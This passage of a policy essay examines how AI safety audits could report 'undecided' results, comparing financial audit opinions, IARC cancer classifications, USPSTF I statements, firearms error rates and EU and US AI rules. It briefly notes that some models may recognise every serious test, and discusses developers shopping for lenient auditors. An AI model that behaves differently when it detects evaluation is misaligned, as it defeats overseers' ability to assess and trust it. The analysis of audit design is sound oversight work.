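An auditor gives a clean opinion after finding a company's accounts free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect readers' decisions. The international standard *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* provides three alternatives for every other case. The choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the actual or possible effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, make up a substantial part of the accounts, or concern information readers need to understand the rest.

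| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is insufficient | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An adverse opinion corresponds to "shown unsafe", and a disclaimer of opinion to "undecided". IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version of the standard, keeps the same three modified opinions.

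An auditor who disclaims an opinion must say so directly and give the reason. The auditor may write only that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, not that they audited them. In extremely rare cases, an auditor disclaims an opinion despite having enough evidence about each uncertainty, because the uncertainties might combine in ways that nobody can assess.

The qualified opinion is harder to interpret, because it covers both known errors and missing evidence. An auditor who found an error writes that the accounts are sound "except for the effects of" the problem. An auditor who could not check something writes "except for the possible effects of" instead. A hurried reader could miss the word "possible", so an AI audit would do better to give the two situations different labels.

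If managers restrict an audit that has already begun, the standard also requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the company and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A company that obstructs its auditor may therefore end up with no audit report.

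An auditor who issues a disclaimer must still describe any other known problems that would have required a modified opinion. The same rule in an AI audit would require the auditor to report a model's known failures even when the finding is "undecided".

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. This rule would transfer less well to AI audits, because their outcomes apply to one risk at a time. "Shown safe" and "undecided" can appear in the same report, provided that nobody mistakes "shown safe" for a verdict on the whole model.

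### Can readers tell weak assurance from strong?

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. An ordinary annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which requires more evidence and ends in a positive statement, such as that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance requires less evidence and typically ends in a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a problem, which is very close to an AI safety audit's finding of "no evidence of dangerous capability".

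Low and Boo (2012), in *Do contrasting statements improve users' understanding of different assurance levels*, tested whether readers notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Each participant read a report that gave one or the other. Some reports included "contrasting statements", which compare the report's amount of evidence and level of assurance with those of the other kind. Low and Boo also measured how much each participant already knew about assurance.

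The rules at the time required contrasting statements only in limited-assurance reports. When reports followed those rules, only the better-informed participants could tell the two levels of assurance apart. An explanation in the report was therefore not enough for the readers who most needed it. The experiment compared stronger and weaker assurance, so it does not show how people read a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no assurance.

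*User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) describes "hybrid" reports, which combine reasonable and limited assurance on companies' social responsibility disclosures. Many AI audits would also be hybrids, since auditors might spend months on cyberattacks and a few days on manipulation. Readers who can't distinguish the two levels of assurance in separate reports will probably struggle to keep track of them within one.

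### Cancer researchers and the "not classifiable" group

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether chemicals, infections, occupations and other agents can cause cancer. It groups them by the strength of the evidence, so a heavily used but weak carcinogen can share a group with a rare and potent one. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version* (2026) gives the number of agents in each group.

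| Group | Meaning | Agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 |

Group 3, the undecided category, holds 47 percent of the agents. In its current assessment rules, IARC (2019) says that a Group 3 classification is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety". It often means that the agent's carcinogenic potential is unknown and that there are significant gaps in research.

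Group 3 combines agents that AI auditors would call "not tested" with others that they would call "undecided", because evidence from humans counts as "inadequate" if nobody has done any studies, if the studies are poor, or if good studies disagree. The group also includes some agents that cause tumours in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

IARC attaches no consequence to a Group 3 classification and leaves regulation to national authorities, which use its findings in their own risk assessments. A classification stands until IARC assesses the agent again.

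Until 2019 there was also a Group 4, which IARC (2015) defined as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". It only ever held one substance, caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon. According to the evaluation reproduced by IPCS INCHEM, an online collection of chemical safety documents, IARC put caprolactam in this group without any relevant studies of people, based on animal evidence suggesting that it did not cause cancer.

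Other substances may have deserved the same verdict. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019) examined a random sample of 100 Group 3 agents to find out whether Group 4 was so small because the evidence rarely supported it or because IARC was reluctant to use it. It concluded that about a quarter of the sample belonged in Group 4. If the same proportion held for all 499 agents then in Group 3, about 125 of them were labeled undecided despite fairly reassuring evidence.

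IARC solved the problem by abolishing Group 4. Its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended merging it into Group 3, partly because the public misunderstood it. The advisers also noted that IARC reviews only agents that there is reason to suspect. To show that such an agent is harmless, scientists would need assurance that their studies had covered every susceptible population, type of exposure and kind of cancer, which the advisers considered "nearly impossible to obtain".

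IARC still has some ways to report a reassuring finding. A working group may now add a sentence to a Group 3 classification describing the agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. IARC also kept separate terms for limited, inadequate and reassuring evidence from animals, although its advisers accepted that the choice among them did not alter an agent's overall group. Specialists who read the full assessment can still distinguish an agent that nobody has studied from one that looks harmless, but people who see only the list of groups can't.

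A document prepared for Kentucky legislators in 2025, *International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) Carcinogenic Classifications*, still listed caprolactam under Group 4, six years after IARC dropped the category. IARC's advisers had similar problems in mind when they decided against merging Groups 2A and 2B, since a merger would have confused the interpretation of past findings and forced national authorities to revise their procedures. Regulators who introduce labels for AI audits may find them just as hard to change later.

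### Do people read Group 3 as "safe"?

IARC evidently expects some readers to make this mistake, since its definition warns against it. *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO*, Science Media Centre Spain's guide to interpreting IARC's messages, likewise explains that an agent in Group 3 may still be carcinogenic and needs more research. These warnings show that experts consider the misreading likely, but not how many people make it.

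There is better evidence about how readers understand Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". The label means there is some evidence of harm, so it is a little stronger than "undecided", but it resembles an AI developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger. In 2011 IARC put the radiofrequency fields from mobile phones in this group. In an online survey about the announcement, most participants misunderstood how likely it was that phones cause cancer and greatly overestimated how large the increase in risk might be.

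IARC says that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning and only mark stronger and weaker evidence. Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") generally requires support from at least two kinds of evidence, including some from exposed people or human cells or tissues, while one kind is enough for Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic"). A reader who has not seen these rules will naturally misread "possibly carcinogenic" as a statement about probability.

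Readers can also apply a finding too widely. ARPANSA's *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* summarises an experiment in which Freudenstein and colleagues randomly divided 629 people into three groups. One group read an excerpt from an IARC press release implying that every source of radiofrequency fields might cause cancer. Another group also read an explanation that the assessment covered only mobile phones. The broader message made people more worried about all the sources, including those outside the assessment. Stating a finding's scope can therefore affect how worried people are, as well as how accurately they understand the finding.

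Newspapers slanted the mobile phone story through their choice of comparisons. According to Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability and risk, some reporters compared phones with exhaust fumes and the pesticide DDT, which made them sound dangerous, while others chose coffee and talcum powder, which made them sound harmless. Both comparisons relied on the same classification, which described only the strength of the evidence.

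### American doctors and the "I statement"

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that advises primary care doctors on screening, counselling and other preventive services. It recommends services graded A or B, suggests offering those graded C to selected patients, and recommends against those graded D. When it can't tell whether a service's benefits outweigh its harms, it issues an "I statement".

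*Enhanced recovery after bariatric surgery*, an Italian consensus statement that uses the American grades, reprints the definition of an I statement, which means that "the current evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms". The studies may be missing, poor or contradictory. A doctor may still offer the service, but the patient should understand the uncertainty.

An I statement can also affect who pays for a service. *A framework for chiropractic training in clinical preventive services* explains that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, covers services graded A or B. Services with an I statement do not get that coverage, so patients may have to pay for them even though nobody has found them ineffective.

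The older wording was more confusing. According to USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language*, grade I meant that the evidence was insufficient "to recommend for or against" providing a service routinely. Grade C also made no recommendation for or against. The panel gave a C when it had at least fair evidence that the service could help but thought the balance of benefits and harms was too close to justify general advice. Doctors therefore received almost the same instruction whether the panel had found a close balance or lacked the evidence to judge it.

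In 2009, Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues described how doctors had reacted to the I "recommendation". Doctors pointed out that it did not recommend anything, and some called it "useless" or "worse than useless". In focus groups, they commonly asked what to do with individual patients when the evidence was insufficient.

The Task Force held a workshop on the problem in 2005. One proposal was to "nuance the I" by adding a suggestion for or against each service. The panel rejected this because it would have meant encouraging doctors to offer services routinely without even moderate certainty that they did more good than harm. Instead, it stopped calling the I a recommendation and renamed it a statement. It also decided to accompany each one with four kinds of information:

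- how much suffering the service might prevent;
- how much harm the service might do;
- what it costs, including the time a doctor could spend on something else;
- how widely doctors already provide it.

Petitti and colleagues illustrate how this could help with three services that all had insufficient evidence, but for which the sensible decision differed. Checking everybody's skin for cancer takes time that a doctor might use to discuss smoking, but a check could be sensible for a patient with heavy sun exposure. Measuring a teenager's blood pressure takes little effort during a routine visit, so a doctor might do it anyway. At the time, lung cancer scans produced many false alarms, some of which led to invasive tests, so a doctor might have decided against them even for a smoker. The decisions were hypothetical, so they do not show that doctors used the information this way.

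Some doctors apparently still read an I statement as advice against a service. MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar*, an article for practising doctors, reminds them that the two are different and that other organisations often recommend services for which the Task Force finds the evidence insufficient. *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* similarly cites guidance that people should not mistake inconclusive results, or a lack of research, for evidence of no effect.

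The evidence on how doctors interpret I statements consists mainly of focus groups, anecdotes and reminders like these, which don't show how common any misreading is. In interviews at four American health plans, researchers asked 41 staff whether their organisation provided the services graded A and B. Six could not answer because they did not know what the grades meant. Those six worked mostly in quality improvement, so practising doctors may well know the system better.

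Medicine also has a widely used scheme without an undecided category. Under GRADE, a method for writing clinical guidelines, every topic gets a strong or weak recommendation, for or against. Petitti and colleagues suggest that the schemes differ because a sick patient and a doctor must choose some course of action, while a healthy person can go without a screening test until the evidence improves.

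That argument depends on the default being acceptable. Readers can accept an "undecided" finding about a new AI model that nobody relies on yet, because they can keep using the old one. The same finding would be less helpful to a hospital that already depends on a model and has to decide whether to switch it off tonight.

### Should "inconclusive" count as an error?

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to work out whether they came from the same gun. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns), or an inconclusive result. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a crime laboratory's quality checks, reports that an examiner there must record the reason for an inconclusive result, and a second examiner must review the decision.

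The same report rejects a common paraphrase of "inconclusive", that the examiner was "not able to exclude" a match. The paraphrase is true but omits that the examiner was equally unable to confirm a match, so a suspect whose gun "could not be excluded" sounds more guilty than the evidence justifies. "Cannot rule out" has the same fault in an AI report. If the evidence is undecided, the developer also cannot confirm that the danger exists, and a reader told only that it cannot be ruled out may take this as a warning.

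The fiercest dispute is over how to calculate examiners' error rates. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that American judges ordinarily consider a technique's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. The rate is hard to calculate because examiners sometimes reach inconclusive results, which are neither right nor wrong, at least on their face.

In the Ames II study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) asked 173 volunteer examiners to make 8,640 comparisons. The estimated rate of false positives, or wrongly reported matches, was 0.656 percent for bullets and 0.933 percent for cartridge cases. False negatives were more common, at 2.87 and 1.87 percent. But *A call for open science in forensics* points out that well over 40 percent of the comparisons were inconclusive.

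An invented example with similar proportions shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets, each pair fired from two different guns. They correctly eliminate 540 pairs, wrongly identify 10 as matches, and call 450 inconclusive. A panel later decides that the marks in 100 of the inconclusive pairs were clear enough to support an elimination.

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Calculation | Error rate |
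|---|---|---|
| Never an error, but part of the total | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Left out altogether | 10 / 550 | 1.8% |
| An error only if the marks were clear enough | 110 / 1,000 | 11% |
| Always an error | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |

A defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet has a 1 percent chance of a false match. When examiners give a definite answer about such a pair, they are wrong 1.8 percent of the time. Across all such pairs, they fail to reach the correct answer 46 percent of the time, which matters to a defendant hoping the test will clear them.

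Critics object that examiners can improve the lower figures without becoming more skilled. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner with an inconclusive option sets two cut-off points, one for identifications and one for eliminations, and calls everything in between inconclusive. If the examiners in the example had moved a cut-off point so that eight of their ten false matches became inconclusive, the first error rate would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 percent.

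Defenders reply that no single number can describe an examiner's performance. In a related dispute about handwriting, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, say they count inconclusive results as neither errors nor correct answers. Counting the bullet results this way gives a false positive rate of 1 percent and a correct elimination rate of only 54 percent. Readers who see both figures can tell that the examiners often gave no answer. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that some marks contain too little information for anyone to decide. It compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which the laboratory can't measure a substance.

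The third row of the table is a sensible compromise, but it needs a rule for deciding when an inconclusive result is wrong, and such rules are scarce. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* discusses a firearms proficiency test in which almost half the responses were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association accepted in a report that some inconclusive answers could be inappropriate, but gave no criteria for identifying them.

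Examiners and prosecutors have cited the low error rates from Ames II when asking courts to admit firearms evidence. A judge who hears "about 1 percent" could reasonably assume that examiners are right about 99 percent of the time. AI auditors could create the same impression if they published how rarely they wrongly clear a dangerous model but not how often they reach no conclusion.

### What do AI audit reports tell their readers?

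Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that the complexity of AI products often hides their reliability, safety and fairness from users. Most people therefore can't check an AI system themselves and depend on what developers and auditors publish, which has often been incomplete.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered nine kinds of context, without judging the quality of the evaluation itself. The average score was 0.86.

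| Context | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Independence and funding | 0.15 |

Of the 20 reports, 18 acknowledged limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions. Readers soon ignore a general warning that tests are imperfect, because it applies to every report. If a report states an assumption, such as that attackers will have no better tools than the testers, readers know when they should stop relying on a particular result. Thirteen reports scored zero for access and resources, so readers could not tell whether a clean result came from a thorough investigation or a hasty one.

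Staufer and colleagues propose that each report include an "audit card" with this information in a standard format, as well as definitions of key terms and a summary for non-technical readers. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to have a standard structure, and would let companies publish a shortened or redacted version while directors, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. This protects secrets, but it creates a risk like the one with IARC's groups. The public might see only that an auditor was undecided, while the company's board learns exactly why.

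Some outsiders have reported undecided AI findings accurately, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative on ChatGPT agent and the news site Transformer on Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. But both employ specialists who write for interested readers, so these examples are little evidence of how well a general newspaper would report such findings or how well its readers would understand them.

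A less careful journalist could slant an undecided finding either way, as newspapers did with mobile phones. A headline about OpenAI's precautionary classification of ChatGPT agent could have read "AI firm finds no proof that chatbot aids bioweapons" or "AI firm fears chatbot could aid bioweapons". Both would have been defensible, but they would have given readers opposite impressions.

### Which wordings worked better?

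Several experiments offer guidance, although none involved AI audits. Low and Boo's results suggest that auditors can't rely on a sentence about limited evidence to inform readers who know little about auditing. The mobile phone experiment suggests that auditors should state exactly which system and which use a finding covers, since people otherwise extend their worries to things nobody assessed.

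*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* reports two experiments on forecasts. Verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and numerical probabilities did the opposite. A reader may therefore take "it is unlikely that the model can do this" to mean "go ahead and use it", even if the auditor meant only to describe the evidence. The paper recommends that experts use numbers for a forecast and give any advice separately.

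Auditors can state their reservations without putting readers off. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* found that caveats made readers more cautious about a scientific claim without noticeably reducing their interest in the story. The source of the uncertainty seems to matter more. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 studies of how communicating uncertainty affects people's trust and beliefs. Most of the harmful effects appeared in studies of disagreement between experts, while other kinds of uncertainty generally had neutral or positive effects. An auditor who is undecided because 100 trials were too few may therefore lose less trust than two auditors who publicly disagree.

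The remaining lessons are inferences from experience in the four fields, and nobody in those fields tested them on readers of AI reports. The trouble with "not able to exclude" suggests naming both things that the auditor could not establish. The doctors' complaints suggest adding information that helps people decide, and IARC's Group 3 suggests stating whether an agent, or a model, has had little testing or a great deal. An undecided finding written along these lines might read:

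> We could not determine whether the model completes this task more or less than 1 percent of the time. It succeeded in 3 of 300 attempts, which is compatible with a rate between about 0.3 and 2.6 percent. We have found neither that the model is safe for this use nor that it exceeds the limit. We will report on a further 2,000 attempts by the end of March.

A regulator could test this cheaply before adopting it by randomly giving people either the full paragraph or the single word "undecided", then asking whether the auditor had found the model safe, unsafe or neither. With about 390 people reading each version, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 60 percent.

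## What would regulators and developers do with an undecided result?

The same undecided audit report can have different consequences depending on the default rule. If the rule allows release when the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can start selling the model the next day. Otherwise, the developer has to wait, change the model or find better evidence.

### How much doubt justifies a delay?

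Suppose an audit ends undecided, and the regulator puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 2 percent. Call the cost of needlessly delaying a safe model 1. If releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much, the expected costs are:

- Release: 0.02 × 100 = 2
- Withhold: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

Withholding has the lower expected loss, even though the model is very probably safe. If an unsafe release would be only 10 times as bad as a needless delay, the expected loss from release falls to 0.2, and releasing is the better choice. The two choices have equal expected loss when an unsafe release is 49 times as bad. Kaur's formula for how strong a clean result must be is based on the same comparison.

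With a ratio of 100, release has the lower expected loss only if the chance of danger is below about 1 percent. With a ratio of 10, the limit is about 9 percent. A regulator can't tell from the word "undecided" where a model falls in that range. One default for every undecided model will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, so the regulator needs the figures as well as the label.

People who agree about the evidence can still weigh delay and harm differently. Much of the cost of a delay falls on the developer, while much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on people who never dealt with the company. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would count it as 10 where the regulator counted it as 100, and would decide to release. Legal liability narrows the gap if it makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause, but they can't yet predict how much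 that will be. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Regulators have a bias in the other direction. The public can see the harm done by a model that a regulator allowed, but rarely notices what it loses when a safe model is delayed. An official who fears blame may act as if an unsafe release were even worse than the public thinks it is. If regulators published the ratio they assume between these two harms, people could at least argue about it.

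### What do current rules do when the evidence is inconclusive?

Rules in Europe and the United States already contain defaults, though none of them uses the word "undecided".

| Rule | Effect of inconclusive evidence | Conclusion required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models above a set amount of training computation | The model keeps its "systemic risk" classification but can go on sale | The European Commission accepts or rejects the developer's arguments |
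| EU code of practice | The developer must withhold, restrict or improve the model | The developer determines that the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer may release the model | A published summary of the developer's risk assessments |
| White House accord | None specified | None specified |

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not "sufficiently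 substantiated" and the developer has not demonstrated that the model lacks systemic risk, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer.

Below the threshold, it is up to the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using a list of criteria. Two models with equally inconclusive evidence about their dangers could therefore be classified differently because one took more computation to train. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

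The classification imposes duties without blocking a release, like the precautionary classifications that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025. A strict default is therefore easier to defend, because a mistake only creates extra work. That work can still add up. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice, assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computation threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

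*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law instead of resolving it. The presumption is an example, because officials can apply it without finding out whether a particular model is dangerous. This is useful when nobody can find out, but it removes some of the pressure to try.

The code of practice is stricter than the Act about release. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the law. Those that don't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55, EU AI Act*). According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026.

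A company that signs the code agrees to proceed with a model only if the model's systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the company has not determined this, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks. Under this wording, the same rule applies to unacceptable and unknown risks, so the default for an undecided result is no release. The rule also covers development and internal use. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model with an undecided result off the market but continue using it internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise.

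The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that users may get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A margin turns some passes into undecided results. If the limit is a 1 percent harm rate and the company halves it to 0.5 percent as a margin, 300 trials without a harmful result are no longer enough, and the company needs 598.

But the company makes the determination itself, using criteria it wrote. It sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. In some cases, it may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The code does not make the company wait for the Office to agree.

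Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If a company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A company may also skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

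The code does not prescribe wording for an outside evaluator's conclusion, so an evaluator could report "undecided" under the current rules. The developer would have to include the evaluator's report in its own report, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision. That description would be a fairly good test of whether the company takes the finding seriously, provided that somebody at the AI Office reads it.

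American rules put more weight on publication. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require a verdict on safety or approval from a state agency, so a developer with inconclusive results can describe them and release the model.

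A company can still bind itself to a stricter rule. METR (2025) offers developers a safety framework template, drawn mainly from the EU code, that includes a section on determining whether risks are acceptable. A company that copied the European no-release rule into the framework it publishes in California would have to follow that rule there too.

New York's legislature tried to set a limit on the risk itself. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 banned releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so inconclusive evidence would probably have favoured the developer. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

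The White House accord is the vaguest. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. These commitments don't specify what form the auditor's conclusion should take or what should follow from it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

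The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts work promptly may therefore have to judge the controls before the company has finished writing the standards for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who never reports would leave a company in the same position as one who reports "undecided".

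The directors on each company's committee could fill some of these gaps by asking the auditor to choose among three defined outcomes and by deciding in advance what the company will do about each. But a company's board can drop a default it adopted itself when a rival is about to release a better model.

### How would developers respond?

If "undecided" means release, a developer gains little from a thorough test. Suppose a model does harm in 2 percent of trials, twice the permitted rate. The more trials the auditor runs, the more likely the audit is to show that the model is unsafe:

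| Independent trials | Chance of "shown unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 300 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

Nearly all the other results would be undecided. A developer that suspected that its model exceeded the limit could raise its chance of release from 15 to 98 percent, without falsifying anything, by paying for 10 trials instead of 1,000.

A no-release default, by contrast, gives developers a strong reason to pay for larger tests, because a small test may be unable to clear even a very safe model. The default therefore affects how much evidence developers collect, as well as what people do with it.

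If an undecided model may go on sale, a developer could also withhold the information auditors need to settle the question, and adverse inferences would only partly deter it. Under the code of practice, once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This gives developers less reason to hide a problem from the official auditor, because somebody else may find it a few months later.

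Third, a developer could shop for a lenient auditor. If a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of getting "undecided" instead of "shown unsafe" from any one auditor, a developer who can try three auditors and publish the best result has about a 66 percent chance of getting at least one "undecided". This assumes that the auditors' judgements are independent, but auditors who use the same tests will often make the same mistake.

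At the moment, an abandoned audit would be hard for outsiders to notice. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which developers and evaluators negotiate private contracts one at a time, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators are. They recommend standard terms for these contracts. One useful term would require every audit to be registered before it begins, so that there is a record of it even if it is abandoned.

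The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, presents outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) as a complement to internal work, for use "where appropriate". The report also acknowledges that technical standards for these tests do not exist yet, which makes results hard to compare. Both points are reasonable for a young field, but a company that can decide when outside testing is appropriate can also avoid it where it expects an unwelcome result.

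A strict default creates problems that more testing can't solve. Some harms are so rare that no feasible number of trials can show they lie below an acceptable rate, and some models may recognise every serious test. If regulators required "shown safe" in these cases, they would ban the model without having found anything wrong with it, and the developer could do nothing to change the result. Regulators who want a ban should announce one. Otherwise they need to accept other evidence, such as proof that safeguards outside the model would contain the harm.

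Withholding a new model can also leave people using a worse one. If a regulator had blocked GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had not shown that it was reliable enough, customers would have kept using a predecessor that was less well aligned according to OpenAI's own tests. Astra compares less favourably on cyberattacks, because it was more capable of them than its predecessor. A default rule for replacements should therefore compare the new model with the old one on each risk and consider what will happen to the old one if the new one is delayed.

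### Would auditors hide behind "undecided"?

An auditor who clears a dangerous model may lose their reputation, and one who condemns a safe model may lose a client and face a lawsuit. It is much harder to prove that an auditor was wrong to be undecided. Suppose an auditor expects a wrong verdict to be ten times as bad for them as the mild embarrassment of reaching none. The auditor will then prefer "undecided" whenever the chance of error is above 10 percent. If new penalties make a wrong verdict 100 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 percent.

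Harsher liability for auditors could therefore produce more undecided results without making verdicts more accurate. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. That would help if those practices included a rule for when an auditor must give a verdict. An auditor who writes "undecided" when the count of failures clearly supports "shown unsafe" should lose the protection.

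The commercial pressure on auditors depends on whether an undecided model can go on sale. If it can, a client with a bad model will push for "undecided", which sounds more cautious than a clearance and is easier for an auditor to justify; if it can't, the client will push for "shown safe". Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's permission to access its next model may feel pressure to soften their findings, even if their fee is the same whatever they conclude.

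The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The researchers left 240 plants under that system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which changed several things together:

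- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Audits showed about 7 percent of plants exceeding the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, which suggests that owners took the consequences of accurate reports seriously.

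The reforms were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement was due to the central fund. An AI regulator that copied only the payment rule might get less than the full benefit. The auditors in Gujarat also had to report a number, so they had no option like "undecided". The results show that auditors will shade a finding to suit the client who pays them, but not whether they would have used an undecided category to do it.

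Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for AI than for a chimney, where an inspector can insert a second probe, because nobody has an independent reading of a model's true capabilities. A regulator could instead give auditors models whose abilities it already knows, mixed in with the real work where possible, and count how often the auditors reach the right verdict. It could pay them for accuracy on those cases, as the researchers did in the second year in Gujarat. The auditors must not be able to tell which models were planted, or they may work harder on those.

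Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers, rather than the audited companies, could pay auditors. They don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on any of them, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. Their third and fourth assurance levels would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

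Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings about the risks they cover, since they lose money if they underestimate those risks. But an insurer whose policy excludes a catastrophic cyberattack, or caps the payout, has little reason to pay an auditor to investigate one. A fund run by a regulator would be a better way to pay for those audits.

Auditors may also struggle to meet conventional limits on how much they depend on one client. In finance, a client becomes a concern when it provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in testing their models employ a few hundred people in total. An auditor with four clients paying equal fees would get 25 percent of its income from each. A limit that every specialist exceeds would not protect anyone,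 which makes a central fund more attractive.

### Which safeguards would work?

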